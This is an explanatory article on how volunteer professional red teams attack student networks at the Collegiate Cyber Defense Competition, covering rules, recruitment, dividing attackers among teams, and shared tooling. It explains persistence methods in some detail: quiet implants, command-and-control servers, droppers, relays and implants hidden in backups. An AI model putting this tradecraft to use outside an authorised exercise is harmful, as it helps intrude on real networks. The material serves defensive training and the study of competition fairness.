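# Volunteer professional red teams in collegiate cyber defense competitions as stand-ins for real attackers

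## How the competition works and who plays the attacker

The Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC) is an annual American series of contests in which university students defend the computer network of a fictional company while volunteer security professionals break into it. The students compete in *blue teams*, normally of eight people from one institution, and the professionals form a *red team* that attacks every blue team. The series runs from January to April and ends in a national final.

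At the 2026 final, seven of the attackers worked from a Las Vegas hotel suite. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, places the network they were attacking in San Antonio, Texas, and the students in makeshift command centers around the country. Ten student teams and one team of AI agents took part. Qweary's *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals* (2026), an attacker's account of the weekend, puts the whole red team at roughly 30 people. When they set off malicious software they had planted across the teams' networks, the scoreboard, which shows whether each team's services are working, went almost entirely red. One blue team had already found and removed the software, so it avoided that outage, although the attackers assigned to it were holding six or seven of its services down by other means.

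It finished sixth among the students. UT San Antonio's *Students from the College of AI, Cyber and Computing identify strengths* (2026) gives the same placing for its own team, so the two accounts almost certainly describe the same contest from opposing sides. The students' captain recalled losing the primary identity systems, which control who can log in to everything else. The team rebuilt them from scratch while business requests kept coming in.

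### An inherited network

Each blue team takes over a working network that someone else has set up badly. "We don't guarantee that it is secure," the founder, Greg White, told The Register (2006), explaining that graduates will meet insecure networks in their first jobs. The students play newly hired staff. At the 2026 Northeast regional, they worked for ChefOps, an invented firm that runs computer systems for food businesses, according to the *2026 Season Regional Blue Team Packet* (2026) from NECCDL, the league that runs the event. Every team at an event starts with identical machines.

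A *scored service* is a website, mail server or similar system that earns points whenever an automatic check finds it working. The check may fetch a web page and compare it with the expected one, so a server that is running but serves the wrong page fails. An *inject* is a business task with a deadline, ranging from resetting a password to moving a website to different software without interrupting it. It may arrive as a vague message from a supervisor that the students have to interpret.

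These duties conflict. The surest way to keep an intruder out of a server is to disconnect it, but a disconnected server scores no points. In *A Student-Hacker Showdown at the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition*, Fogie (2006) describes watching a team whose router the red team kept getting into. When the students tried to lock the router down completely, they accidentally cut off all their servers from the scoring system, which more or less took them out of the competition.

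Teams also lose points when the red team breaks in. A good *incident report*, the blue team's written account of an attack, can win back some of those points.

### Roles and rules

In NCCDC's *Rules and Requirements* (2025), the national organization's rules for the 2026 season, each group has a color.

| Team | Members | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | Students from one institution | Defend the network, run its services and complete injects |
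| Red | Penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission for a living | Play outside hackers trying to get into the blue teams' systems |
| Black, or operations | Competition officials | Build the environment and run the event |
| White | Competition officials | Observe the blue teams, judge them and check that they follow the rules |
| Orange | Volunteers | Play customers and employees |
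| Gold | Volunteers | Handle support and communication |

The word *organizers* covers the black, white, orange and gold teams. Regional packets sometimes use the colors differently. National CyberWatch Center's *2025 Mid-Atlantic Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition Qualifier Team Packet* (2025) describes a black team of judges who watch over teams competing from their own campuses, and a green team that provides technical help.

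Competitors must be full-time students unless they are in their final semester, and may compete for at most five seasons. Each institution enters one team, registers up to twelve people for it, and picks up to eight of them for each event, no more than two of whom may be graduate students. The coach, a member of the faculty or staff, may not advise the team during an event, even overnight. Coaches also may not serve as red team members or organizers at any CCDC event, which keeps people with a stake in the result from taking part in the attack.

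Students may not attack any system outside their own network, whether it belongs to the red team or to another university, and a team that does is disqualified immediately. Defenders may cut an intruder's connection, but they bear any loss of points if this also blocks the scoring checks. They may not start a conversation with a red team member during live hours, though they can talk freely at dinners and receptions. They also may not use outside help or private online storage. Software written by team members must have been on a public site for at least three months, and the team must declare it and then leave it unchanged. Because those tools are public, the attackers can read them. The red team brings what one of its leaders, Alex Levinson, described to the newspaper as custom malware that the students "have never seen before."

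The national rules cover the students' conduct far more extensively than the red team's. NCCDC's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that attackers may delete files, stop services and break the systems that earn points. It lists their goals, in order, as getting in, stealing sensitive data and disrupting operations. The Mid-Atlantic packet adds capturing particular files and leaving others behind as proof of access. It also confines the red team to the competition environment and requires it to follow rules of engagement, the agreed limits on the attack. The national rules on professional behavior apply to red team members as well as students.

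### How an intruder stays in

Larkfield Supply, an invented company that sells garden tools, illustrates what the defenders face. Its network has a firewall, four servers and two office workstations. The network in the Mid-Atlantic qualifier is somewhat larger, with a firewall, seven servers and two workstations. One of Larkfield's servers runs the web shop, one holds the customer database and one handles mail. The fourth is the directory server, which stores everyone's accounts and controls who can log in to the other machines.

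Larkfield's last administrator never changed the factory password on the web shop. A red team member tries it at 9:15 and gets in. The attacker then installs an *implant*, software that stays on the compromised machine and lets the attacker return or send it commands. Every few minutes the implant connects to a server run by the red team and checks for commands. That server and the channel the messages travel through are the attacker's *command and control*. Larkfield's firewall lets the implant's connection through because it was set up to block connections from outside, and this one starts from inside.

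By 9:30 the attacker has moved to the directory server and created an extra administrator account with a name that looks like an employee's.

At 9:40 the students change the web shop's password, which closes the original hole but leaves the implant in place. At 10:30 they find the implant and delete it, but the attacker logs in with the extra account and installs another. The implant and the account are both forms of *persistence*, meaning a way for an attacker to keep access or regain it after being removed. The students have to find every one, because the attacker can use any they miss.

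Defenders can restore a damaged machine from a *snapshot*, a saved copy of its state, but this may not remove the attacker. Suppose Larkfield's students saved the web shop at 10:00, when the attacker was already inside. Restoring that snapshot brings back the implant. A snapshot from before the competition has no implant, but it has the factory password and lacks every repair the students have made since. National CyberWatch Center's *Preparing for the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC)*, a guide for teams from about 2013, reports that red teams had broken in early enough for restored copies to contain their access. The guide also quotes David Cowen, the red team's captain in 2013, who pointed out that the attacker knows the students must bring a reinstalled system back online as fast as they can.

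Students often cannot restore a machine themselves. In the Mid-Atlantic qualifier, they ask technical support to do it and take a penalty. At the Northeast regional, the black team returns a server to its original state for a charge.

### From qualifier to national final

NCCDC's *Registration* page for 2026 lists qualifiers from mid-January to late February, nine regional competitions from the end of February to late March, and a final on April 24–26. Regional winners go to the final, and the Northeast packet says a runner-up can enter a wildcard event for a remaining place. This explains how nine regions can produce ten student finalists, although news accounts describe all ten as regional winners.

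According to the national organizers, teams in qualifiers earn points by solving challenges, removing malware and correcting bad settings, while regionals center on running services and completing injects. Some regions depart from this pattern. The 2025 Mid-Atlantic qualifier, for example, had scored services, injects and a red team active throughout, so a qualifier result means little unless the reader knows whether a red team was attacking.

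That qualifier had seven hours of scoring in one day. The 2026 Northeast regional scheduled six hours on Friday and five on Saturday, including lunch, with debriefings on Sunday. The national final has eight or more hours of competition a day, according to UT San Antonio's Center for Infrastructure Assurance and Security (CIAS), and students in 2026 competed for two days.

CIAS ran the first competition. The idea came from a February 2004 workshop of educators, students, officials and industry representatives in San Antonio, according to NCCDC's *Our History*. White, who directed the center, worried that the academics would form a committee, and three Texas universities went ahead with a regional contest instead. Five schools took part in April 2005. The first national final followed in 2006, and by 2019 the series had grown to 241 schools and 2,880 participants.

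The competition has had a red team from the start, or nearly so. White's conference slides, CIAS (2006), describe the first national event as very similar to the 2005 one, with a red team of industry professionals playing the attackers normally found on the internet. Early red teams had fewer restrictions than later ones. At the 2006 Mid-Atlantic regional, Fogie found that the rules barred the four attackers from hurting anyone or flooding the network with traffic, but from little else. On the second night they climbed a ladder outside the competition room, came in through the ceiling, and installed hidden access on the students' machines. CIAS's *2007 National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition Team Packet* (2007) limited after-hours access to the competition areas to operations staff. It also described the red team as "non-biased, volunteer, commercially experienced", which is still a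 fair description.

### An attacker who reacts

CCDC organizers standardize nearly every part of the event so that teams' scores can be compared. Every team gets the same machines and receives the injects at the same moment, and the service checks run automatically. The red team is the exception, because its members watch what the defenders do and then choose their next move.

While checking a machine for traces of the attack at the 2026 final, Qweary found a record of typed commands that included the password for a powerful account a student had created. The attackers used the account for the rest of the competition. No one could have planned that before the event. On the second day, the same blue team's firewall shut out several experienced attackers, and their leader took down the service that translates names into network addresses. Qweary attributed this to pure frustration. The service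 was still down an hour later.

One red team also attacks every blue team, and fairness depends on that. The 2013 guide tells students that all teams receive the same attacks. That can be true of software prepared in advance and planted on every team's systems, but the later attacks cannot all be the same, because a human attacker looks for another route when a defender blocks one, and a careless defender may give away a password.

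The red team does not compete for a place in the final ranking, and its members are supposed to help the students get better at defending. Andy Green, a lecturer in information security quoted by Kennesaw State University (2017), considered an educational mindset the most important attribute a red team can have. Fogie saw an example of this in 2006, when the attackers were well ahead and were told to take a break because the students were overwhelmed. Individual members can still be competitive. Qweary added up the points from accepted attack reports and judged the group's total about average for the red team.

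Anyone who runs such a red team or reads its results has to decide what this kind of attacker is good for and what a result against it proves. Participants disagree about how realistic the competition is. Kalen McNab of the 2026 champions, quoted in Dakota State University's *DSU wins National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition title* (2026), thought it reflected dealing with intruders who try to stay unnoticed. A former competitor quoted in the 2013 guide said CCDC had helped more at work than 90% of what the classroom had taught, but that it was "of course not" completely realistic.

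## Recruiting the volunteers and dividing them among student teams

Some CCDC attackers are not professional penetration testers. Qweary was working as a locksmith and in their first year of red teaming when invited to the 2026 final. At that year's Western regional, the red team of about 30 included five members of the national red team and eight students, according to Qweary's *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (2026). Stephen Kangas, whom Strom interviewed after a Pacific Rim regional for *Behind the scenes at a regional NCCD competition*, had worked in IT for decades, mostly on the defensive side.

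People usually join a red team by knowing someone or by asking. Dimmock (2017), in *Red Teaming for Pacific Rim CCDC 2017*, tells interested readers to contact their regional director. SWCCDC, which runs the Southwest region, has a sign-up form for volunteers but manages the red team separately and asks prospective attackers to contact it directly. Many attackers then return for years, as Tenable's *Mid-Atlantic CCDC* (2011) noted of that region's red team. David Cowen, the captain in 2013, and Egyp7, a well-known hacker who attacked at the 2016 final, were both still attacking in 2026. Egyp7 also brought Qweary into the Western red team.

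Volunteers fit all this around their jobs, which leaves little time to prepare. Qweary received a request on April 13, 2026, to keep the dates of the final free, an invitation on April 19, and access to the red team's systems on April 22, two days before the start. Raphael Mudge, a regular at the finals of the 2010s, arrived at the 2013 final exhausted from two other exercises that week and had 45 minutes to get his tools ready.

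### Vetting and paid-for places

CCDC has no common entrance standard for attackers. For a practice event in December 2014, CSSIA's *2014 Invitational CCDC Team Pack* (2014) called for professional penetration testers approved by the competition director and industry representatives. NCCDC tells volunteers that the more technical roles may require an interview and a résumé. The US Department of Energy's CyberForce Competition, a similar student contest, requires attackers to pass a short "capture the flag", a set of hacking puzzles, before they can join (*Red Volunteer*, 2024). Such a test screens out people who can't attack, but it can't show whether the rest have the educational mindset that Andy Green, quoted by Kennesaw State University, put first.

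NCCDC requires anyone who has served on a red team, or in any other role besides competitor, to get the regional director's approval before joining a blue team. It also bars competitors from taking any role at an event outside their home region in the same season. These rules presumably exist because former attackers know things about the red team's methods that other students don't.

Some red team places come with a sponsorship. For the 2026 final, NCCDC's *Sponsorship Opportunities* lists one place with a $16,000 package, two with a $24,000 package and three with a $40,000 package. These packages also give sponsors the finalists' résumés three, seven or fourteen days early, respectively. NCCDC's *2025 CCDC Sponsor Opportunities* shows that regional terms vary. The Mid-Atlantic region offered two places to the sponsor whose name went on the competition and required the people filling them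 to be qualified. The Midwest also offered places, although its most expensive package cost only $5,000. Pacific Rim offered sponsors a chance to view the red team but did not mention joining it.

A volunteer attacker's employer may have paid for their place on the red team, and may hope to hire the students they are attacking.

### What the volunteers want

Some volunteers, like the students, are looking for work. Several people at the Western regional offered to help Qweary find a full-time red team job, and Qweary was thrilled to work beside attackers whose papers had been part of a long self-education. Kangas wanted to understand attackers so he could defend better. Cyber Advisors' *CCDC 2023* (2024) collects impressions from several penetration testers who volunteered in Minnesota. One had competed as a student more than a decade earlier and found a first security job through people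 from CCDC. Another wanted to give something back and enjoyed attacking people who were defending in real time. A third came away humbled and feeling a little behind the other experts.

Mudge was open about his commercial interest. He developed Cobalt Strike, a program that professional attackers use to control compromised machines and share access to them. He had volunteered since 2008, mainly to meet the students and learn from his peers. But in his account of the 2013 final for Cobalt Strike (2013), he wrote that since 2011 he had also come "with an agenda of exercising my tools". By his count, 15 of the 20 attackers at that final used his program, and 12 of them used no other attack platform. His company supplied it to the national and regional red teams.

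This skewed the attacks toward one company's product, which most of the intruders used that weekend. It probably didn't affect the ranking much, because eight of the ten blue teams faced at least one attacker who was using it. The effect on what students learned to defend against is more worrying. A team that had trained to spot Cobalt Strike would have had an advantage in 2013 that it might not have had against an intruder with other tools. Some teams evidently trained that way, because two years later, in a post for Cobalt Strike (2015), Mudge warned finalists against fixating on his program or any other single toolset.

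That post also gave students detailed advice on blocking the red team, including its use of his own software. In a separate Cobalt Strike guide for red teams, he advised leaders not to force one toolset on their people, but to choose one other than his if they insisted. The red teams also benefited from his interest. Tenable's main lesson from the 2011 Mid-Atlantic attackers was the value of sharing access, which the attackers did with Armitage, the program on which Cobalt Strike builds.

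Other volunteers also experiment. One trial, which Dan Borges describes in *Red Teaming at NCCDC 2016* (2016), gave students a harder and realistic problem. Borges, a security engineer, controlled machines at the final through an ordinary administration product, the kind companies use to manage their own servers, because he had long wanted to see whether students would recognize it as an attack. They noticed and investigated it, then left it running for much of the competition.

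A recruiter's motives could distort a ranking more than a toolmaker's. Someone who hopes to hire from one university has a reason to go easy on its team, or to push it harder to see who copes. None of these volunteers describes such a case, but a red team leader can avoid the conflict of interest by not assigning sponsors' employees to teams they are recruiting from.

### Three ways to divide the work

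In the simplest arrangement, every volunteer attacks every student team. Mudge called this the usual practice at regionals. *Red Teaming at WRCCDC 2015* (Borges, 2015) describes attackers at the Western regional targeting the services and machines they knew best on every team's network and sharing access as they got it. The region still worked this way in 2026, when one attacker broke into every student team's wireless router and another wrote a script that switched lights and sirens on and off at every industrial control panel the students hadn't unplugged.

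This way, every team faces each expert's skills, and a small group can cover many teams. Mudge suggested that leaders who want students to face a variety of attacks assign one group to websites, another to Windows machines, and another to wireless networks. Without a plan like this, he warned, the red team falls into "organized chaos", with attackers going after whatever is open. Red team members also don't get to know any one blue team well. Borges wrote up his 2015 attacks partly because some teams hadn't had the one-on-one debriefing they wanted.

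The national final uses *red cells*, small groups that each concentrate on one blue team. In 2013, cell members could attack other teams, but they had to put their own first and avoid interfering with the colleagues assigned to the others. By 2026, each cell had one leader, and cells very rarely attacked each other's teams. Members usually split the work by specialty. In 2016, Borges and Alex Levinson formed a two-person cell against eight students. Borges took the Windows machines, Levinson took the Linux machines, and both worked on web applications and the most critical servers. Kangas's Pacific Rim cell had four people, whose specialties included email, websites, databases and different operating systems.

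Mudge recommended cells for an event meant to teach students to hunt an intruder already established in their network. Cells also produce better feedback, because two people who have spent a weekend inside one network can tell its defenders exactly what went wrong. However, using cells requires a much larger red team.

A cell can still lose all its access if the students it attacks defend well. Some red teams therefore add a specialist group that keeps access to every blue team's network and restores it to any cell that needs it. At Pacific Rim in 2017, a "Windows Meta Team" did this alongside the red cells, managing more than 100 connections to compromised machines at a time. It kept one server solely for getting back into networks where the attackers had lost all other access. Dimmock served on both the meta team and a cell at that event, so one person can do both jobs. Mudge called the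 specialists at the national final "shell sherpas" (a shell is a connection through which an attacker can give a machine commands).

By 2015 Borges had seen both the Western free-for-all and Pacific Rim's cells, and he wanted to combine them. Each cell would have an extra member who used its best attacks against all the other blue teams, while the rest stayed on the blue team assigned to them. He thought the national red team already worked much like this.

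The choice depends heavily on the number of volunteers. Suppose ten blue teams each defend a copy of Larkfield Supply's network and the leader has 12 volunteers. Assigning one attacker per team leaves two people to hold access for everyone, but few people can competently attack the firewall, web shop, database, mail server and directory server alone. Three groups of four, divided by type of machine, could attack every machine with some expertise, though not for long. With 24 volunteers, the leader can form ten cells of two and still have four people to hold access, so cells become the better choice.

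### Attackers per team

The table combines Mudge's figures for the earlier finals with Qweary's for the 2026 season. The last row covers an invitational, a practice event held earlier that season.

| Event | Attackers | Blue teams | Attackers per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 final | 20 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 2015 final | 20–30, in cells of two or three | 10 | 2–3 |
| 2026 Western regional | About 30 | 9 | 3.3 |
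| 2026 final | About 30 | 11 | 2.7 |
| Western invitational | 8–12 | 45 | 0.18–0.27 |

At the invitational, each attacker had roughly four to six teams to cover, and Qweary admitted to lacking the skills, tools and mental capacity to keep track of so many networks. The 2026 final had 10 to 15 times as many attackers per team. If both events ran for eight hours a day and the attackers split their time evenly among teams, an invitational team would have faced about 85 to 130 minutes of attacker time a day, compared with nearly 22 hours of combined attacker time for a team at the final.

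The number of attackers per team is only a rough measure of how much attention each team gets. A script can attack every team at once, and AI agents can let one person cover more teams. The 30 attackers at the Western regional were also spread over two days, so fewer may have been working at any one time. Cells also vary in size, which an average doesn't show. Qweary's cell had four members at the 2026 final, while The Star names only two attackers, Cowen and Evan Anderson, against the team of AI agents. Both were veterans, which may have made up for their smaller number.

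A leader also can't predict how many volunteers will take part. While preparing for the Western regional, Qweary expected about ten attackers, or roughly one per team, but three times as many took part. Other regions run short of volunteers, and in *Building Swarnam* (2026), Qweary mentions talk of using AI to supplement their red teams.

A team that kept its services running through the invitational may have defended well, or it may have faced few attackers. Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude placed 10th of 28 teams at a Western qualifier in February 2025, but that the attackers targeted it less aggressively than they did the human teams. Its placing therefore probably overstates how well it defended.

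### Is it fair to give each team different attackers?

When Mudge described the cells to his girlfriend, she objected that one team might get less skilled attackers than another. He replied that in 2013 every team's network started the event with the same planted means for attackers to get back in. Before he concentrated on his assigned blue team, he checked that the red team had access to every team's Windows machines. Discoveries then spread from cell to cell. Matt Weeks, one of the attackers, found a backdoor that the organizers had left on an internal machine, and the other cells used it to attack the networks of their assigned teams.

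By 2015 Mudge could point to more things that helped keep the attacks on different blue teams even. Every cell leader had proved themselves at an earlier final, and the red team expected each one to be able to handle a blue team alone. A cell that lost its access could get it back from the shell sherpas, so students could shut out a weak cell only by finding everything the whole red team had planted. Rivalry also helped, because no attacker wanted their own cell's blue team to win. When one cell stole a database of personal details, the others dropped what they were doing and went after the same data.

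These measures reduce the risk that a team gets an easy weekend more than the risk that it draws an exceptional cell. Shared access gives every cell a minimum to work with, but a more skilled attacker will still do more with it, as Qweary did by finding a student's password at the 2026 final.

Mudge considered the 2013 final the fairest he had seen, but he was one of the attackers, and nobody can check his judgment from the points alone, because a cell that takes few points may be weak or may have faced strong students. Qweary took the second view and called an average total exactly what an attacker should want against a team that fought so hard. An organizer could separate the two explanations by moving cells between blue teams partway through the competition, but then each cell would know its teams less well and give them worse feedback.

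Red teams also treat blue teams differently on purpose. In 2018 the national red team had live charts showing which blue teams were doing well and which "could use some extra attention" (Borges, *Red Teaming at NCCDC 2018*, 2018). At the 2026 Western regional, the red team's leader raised and lowered the pressure on particular teams during the event. The RIT Red Team, a student-run group that attacks in other competitions, stresses impartiality but tells recruits it will attack more skilled teams more aggressively.

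Whether it is fair to reassign attackers during the event depends on the event's purpose. If the aim is to teach, it makes sense to send more attackers at the teams that are coping easily and fewer at those that are overwhelmed. But this narrows the gap between strong and weak teams, so the final scores understate how much better the winners were. An organizer who mainly wants to compare teams would do better to fix the allocation beforehand and record any change.

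*Timely Feedback in Unstructured Cybersecurity Exercises* (2017) describes an exercise in which professional attackers followed a scenario written in advance, so that five blue teams of four would face an equal load. This makes scores easier to compare, but the attackers give up much of their freedom to respond to the defenders.

### How the division breaks down

Attackers who work side by side can interfere with each other. Two people attacking from the same network address will disrupt each other's connections, so in 2013 Cowen gave every attacker a separate range of addresses. Red teams also reserved addresses in a spreadsheet, which Borges found annoying. In *The Importance of CCDC Red Team Tooling* (2017), he lists address clashes and trouble sharing notes among red teams' old problems, and credits Levinson with a service that hands out addresses automatically. Attackers can also interfere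 with each other inside a victim's network. Mudge did little to the Unix machines in 2013 because he didn't want to disrupt his colleagues' work.

If no red team member is responsible for a particular blue team, the red team may hardly attack it. One of the testers in the Cyber Advisors article recalled an earlier event at which the red team "just kind of randomly attacked" the students. At the 2023 qualifier for Minnesota and Indiana, the attackers recorded what they did to each team, and afterwards found no attack on a team that had been offline for most of the day. They suspected that the students had locked down their own network so tightly that it stopped working. Without the record, everyone might have blamed the red team for the outage. A leader who checks such a record at midday can still send someone to attack a team that has been missed.

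A red team can also come to depend on one machine or one person. In 2013, simultaneous attacks on eight blue teams ran through a single server that Mudge had set up. In a later guide, he told red teams never to put all their activity through one server. He recommended a server for each cell, two more for the group maintaining access, and a backup way into every network in case students found the first. Dimmock's meta team added a spare server partway through the 2017 event in case the defenders blocked the others.

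Expertise is harder to duplicate. Qweary spent much of the first day of the 2026 Western regional alternating between attacking and helping student attackers set up an AI tool Qweary had built. When the tool didn't do what they expected, some students fell back on less effective attacks. Qweary's remedy was to spend a day or two with new attackers before the next event, preparing their machines and working habits.

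## Preparing shared tools for access and persistence

Red teams build most of their tools before the event, because the easiest ways into a student network start to close once the students change the passwords they inherited. Scanning programs list the machines on each student network and the services they offer. Other programs try the obvious ways in, such as default passwords and old, unpatched flaws. Implants and changes to a machine's settings keep the access open. The implants report to command-and-control servers at addresses the attackers choose in advance. The team, which can have up to 30 people, also needs a shared record of who has access to which machine, and with what password.

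Getting into the students' systems is easier than staying in them. The Northeast organizers warn students in NECCDL's *Red Team Advice* that the red team receives the team packet and so already knows every password in it. A malware analyst who attacked at Michigan's competition wrote in LevelBlue's *Mimicking Attackers* that persistence was about half the work, because the students are looking for anything out of place.

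Levinson and Borges (2018), in *I'll See Your Missile and Raise You A MIRV*, pointed out that attackers had plenty of software for breaking in and plenty of implants, but no good way to install a whole set of implants together. A *dropper* is a program that installs other programs. The *initial drop* is the set of implants that the red team places in every blue team's network in the opening minutes, the same set for each team.

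### Quiet implants and working tools

Reading files, recording keystrokes or stopping services creates activity that an alert student can see, so red teams use one set of tools for this work and another to keep their access. The tools that keep access are quiet implants, which contact their server only briefly to collect any orders. Mudge called them a lifeline in his 2015 advice to finalists, written for Cobalt Strike. If the students remove a working tool, the red team orders a quiet implant to restore it.

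Mudge recounts in Cobalt Strike's *WRCCDC* (2013) that he spent most of the 2013 Western regional doing this for his colleagues. Students who saw an ordinary program connecting to a strange address might end the connection and block the address. That would lock out only the working tool, because the quiet implants reported to other servers. Dimmock planned the 2017 Pacific Rim servers around the same habit. Blue teams there tended to block what they saw and move on, so his group didn't expect anyone to investigate the servers.

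Suppose the initial drop puts a quiet implant on Larkfield Supply's mail server at 9:05, and the implant checks in with server A every half hour. At 1:00 an attacker wants to read the staff's mail and leaves an order on server A. The implant collects it at 1:05 and starts a working tool, which connects to server B. At 1:20 a student notices an open connection from the mail server to an unfamiliar address. The students end the program, block server B at the firewall and write an incident report. At 1:35 the implant checks in with server A as usual, and the attacker has it start the working tool again, this time connected to server C.

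This looks like a second break-in to the students. They may spend the next hour repairing the mail software, which nobody has attacked. They would do better to ask what started the program they removed, since the answer would lead them to the quiet implant. Another clue is in the firewall's log, which shows a brief connection to one address at five and thirty-five minutes past every hour.

The students could also stop the implant without finding it. A mail server needs to do little besides reach other mail servers and look up network names. If the firewall allows only that, the implant can't connect directly to server A. Mudge thought restrictions on outgoing connections hurt the red team more than anything else students did. These restrictions don't stop every implant, because some hide their messages in name lookups. One backdoor at the 2014 final tried several routes out of the network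 and, if they all failed, looked for instructions in a shared online document.

Mudge warned that removing a working tool accomplishes little before students understand how the attacker keeps returning, but he also told them to remove anything obvious, since it might be the red team's last foothold. Students can follow both pieces of advice by first noting what started the tool, then removing it and keeping the incident open.

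A red team can make its hidden access harder to remove by using several methods. In Cobalt Strike's *CCDC Red Teams*, Mudge recommended combining his implant with a few changes to settings and an implant from another source. He particularly liked changes to settings because students get no hint of one that the attackers never use. The Michigan analyst built a three-part kit. One part kept two copies of the implant running, so that if students removed one, the other took over. At the 2026 Western regional, Qweary planted an obvious extra account for one blue team to find, hoping the defenders would feel safe after deleting it.

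Several implants may still share a weakness. At the 2013 final, Mudge's backdoors all fetched their next component from the same few addresses. He wrote in his account for Cobalt Strike that a student who examined one backdoor could have found those addresses and blocked the others.

### From personal kits to one package

Red team members at first brought their own tools and mostly used them alone. Tenable's *The Mid-Atlantic Regional CCDC 2010 Event Part I* describes a captain who assigned roles to the red team and "smart" members who installed several ways back into each system. According to the conference program, Cowen's *Running a successful Red Team* (2012) would include advice on making a team out of "solo super stars".

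Personal kits were still common in 2013. *NECCDC Red Team* (2013) describes several tools that an attacker from the security company Praetorian built for the Northeast regional, partly to help tell stronger blue teams from weaker ones. At that year's final, Mudge brought a small program he had written because antivirus software recognized most of the standard ones. Besides the address ranges that Cowen handed out, the red team already shared a system that Levinson and two colleagues had built for keeping notes and tracking the team's activity.

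The Michigan analyst's kit shows how much can go wrong when one person builds and tests everything. The analyst had left out a component, so the students' machines displayed an error message about it, and a couple of teams installed it themselves. The implants then couldn't connect back because the student networks had no internet access. By the time the organizers fixed that, most teams had restored a snapshot, which wiped out the malware, and only a couple of implants ever connected.

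The first attempts to combine kits also depended on one person. Nexus Decode's *Intro to Using GScript for Red Teams* (2018), a post on Borges's blog, describes how attackers used to send their implants to a colleague, who added each one to a dropper by hand. This became a rush at the start of the event. The group then tried a shared folder, where members left their implants and later collected a single program containing all of them.

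By the 2016 Western regional, the red team was trying to solve two old problems: students blocked the machines it scanned from, and its persistence was patchy across different kinds of system. According to Nexus Decode's *Red Teaming at WRCCDC 2016* (2016), Levinson built a group of machines that each changed address after carrying out a task. Attackers controlled them through a chat program, which also kept a log. Borges prepared a Windows dropper with implants from the whole red team, and did the same at the final a month later for the specialists who held access for everyone. He was also testing an administration product as an implant, but he noted in *Red Teaming at NCCDC 2016* that its Linux version didn't fit well into the Linux dropper and so reached fewer machines.

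In 2017 the shared dropper became part of a shared infrastructure, which *The Importance of CCDC Red Team Tooling* describes as several connected services. One assigned addresses, which ended the clashes and replaced the spreadsheet, and the red team could still list afterwards who had used which address. Another scanned the student networks repeatedly and compared the results. Relays sat between the student networks and the red team's own servers, so students who traced a download found a relay rather than the server controlling the implants. The developers also shared code, so a method written for one implant could be reused in another.

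For the 2018 final, the red team combined these tools into one package to use against every blue team. It held more than seven implants for Windows and five for Linux, written by different red team members. Combining them let Borges settle conflicts beforehand, such as two implants using the same file name. The red team also connected its servers to a common page that showed which implants were still reporting from each team during the event. Borges reports in *Red Teaming at NCCDC 2018* that every attacker at the final used the package.

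| Year | What the red team shared | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Addresses divided by hand, a system for notes and activity | Address clashes, lost notes |
| 2016 | A Windows dropper with many members' implants, scanners that changed address | Patchy persistence, blocked scanners |
| 2017 | Automatic addresses, repeated scans, relays and common code | Spreadsheets, blocked servers, duplicated work |
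| 2018 | One package for all blue teams, a live view of its implants | Uneven treatment, conflicts between implants |

A mistake in the common package affects every blue team at once, whereas a failure in a personal kit affects only one attacker. Students who take the package apart can also find a complete list of what the red team has installed. Some blue teams began taking it apart at the 2016 Western regional. Borges was pleased, and planned to disguise the contents before the final.

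### Gaming the game

A competition network carries little ordinary traffic, so almost anything unusual on it comes from the red team. Students can also use this to defend themselves without identifying an actual intrusion. Borges called this "gaming the game" and admitted that students who blocked every odd connection had done very well.

At Larkfield, for example, the students might notice that all the harmless visitors to the web shop come from two groups of addresses, one used by the scoring check and the other by the volunteers playing customers. Blocking every other address would keep out most of the attackers without lowering the students' score, but a real garden shop that did this would shut out its customers too.

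Blue teams used other shortcuts too. At Pacific Rim, they usually worked out which addresses belonged to the red team and treated that traffic differently. Some teams knew that Mudge rented servers from Amazon, so they blocked all of Amazon's addresses. In a 2015 Cobalt Strike post about the opening minutes of a competition, he considered this outside the spirit of the event but left the decision to the judges. At the 2013 Western regional, one team stayed offline for the entire event. Staying offline prevents most attacks, but it also defeats most of the competition's purpose.

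The red team responded in 2017 by making the competition network look more like the internet. Scans came from large numbers of changing addresses, many used only once, so blocking one helped a student very little. Implants could carry long lists of spare servers, and to cut them off, students had to examine the program to learn how it chose a server. At the Western regional that year, Borges also replaced readable scripts with compiled programs that take more work to analyze. Nexus Decode's *Red Teaming at WRCCDC 2017* (2017) reports that each machine ended up with five extra programs and more than 40 changed security settings. Borges still expected students to find them easily.

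Students could also take a shortcut by restoring a machine from a snapshot without learning how the attackers got in. By 2018 the red team was getting its implants into the backups, and Borges wrote that students could no longer rely on securing their machines and restoring them.

Good defense is hard to separate from gaming. Borges himself told students in 2016 to look for files that had changed since the start of the competition. That is good advice for a contest with a known starting time, but a company rarely knows when its intruder arrived. He also praised teams that allowed only the connections they needed, which is sound practice anywhere and stops much of the same traffic as banning odd connections. A judge can ask whether the students would keep a rule if the company had real customers. Larkfield could keep its limits on the mail server's outgoing connections, but not a ban on every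 unfamiliar visitor to the shop.

Organizers can discourage gaming by having the volunteer customers connect from many unpredictable addresses, so that a careless ban loses a team points. They also have to keep students from reporting the scoring check as an attack. NECCDL warns students against this mistake, and extra noise on the network makes it easier to make.

Borges reported that the new tools removed old obstacles for the red team, but nobody seems to have measured whether students investigated more as a result. A leader could find out by counting how many incident reports explain how an implant worked and how many only list a blocked address.

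### The initial drop as an experimental control

Comparisons between blue teams are easier to trust if every team starts in the same condition. The teams have identical machines, and the initial drop puts the same implants on them. If one team has removed the implants by noon and another hasn't, the difference is evidence about the defenders. The competition rules published by Illinois State University call for an "unbiased Red Team", and a common drop is the most practical way to provide one at the start.

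The timing of the red team's first installation of its tools determines what a comparison between student teams measures. At the finals Mudge described, students and attackers got access at the same moment, and the red team was in almost immediately. At the 2013 Western regional, the students had a two-hour head start. Stronger teams can secure more machines in two hours, so they start with fewer infections than weaker teams because of their own defensive work.

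The red team verifies the drop by waiting for the implants to report in. When Mudge ran the scripts, his first priority was to check that every team was "hooked the same way" before he moved on. At the 2013 final he couldn't confirm this at first, because he hadn't yet set up the server his implants reported to.

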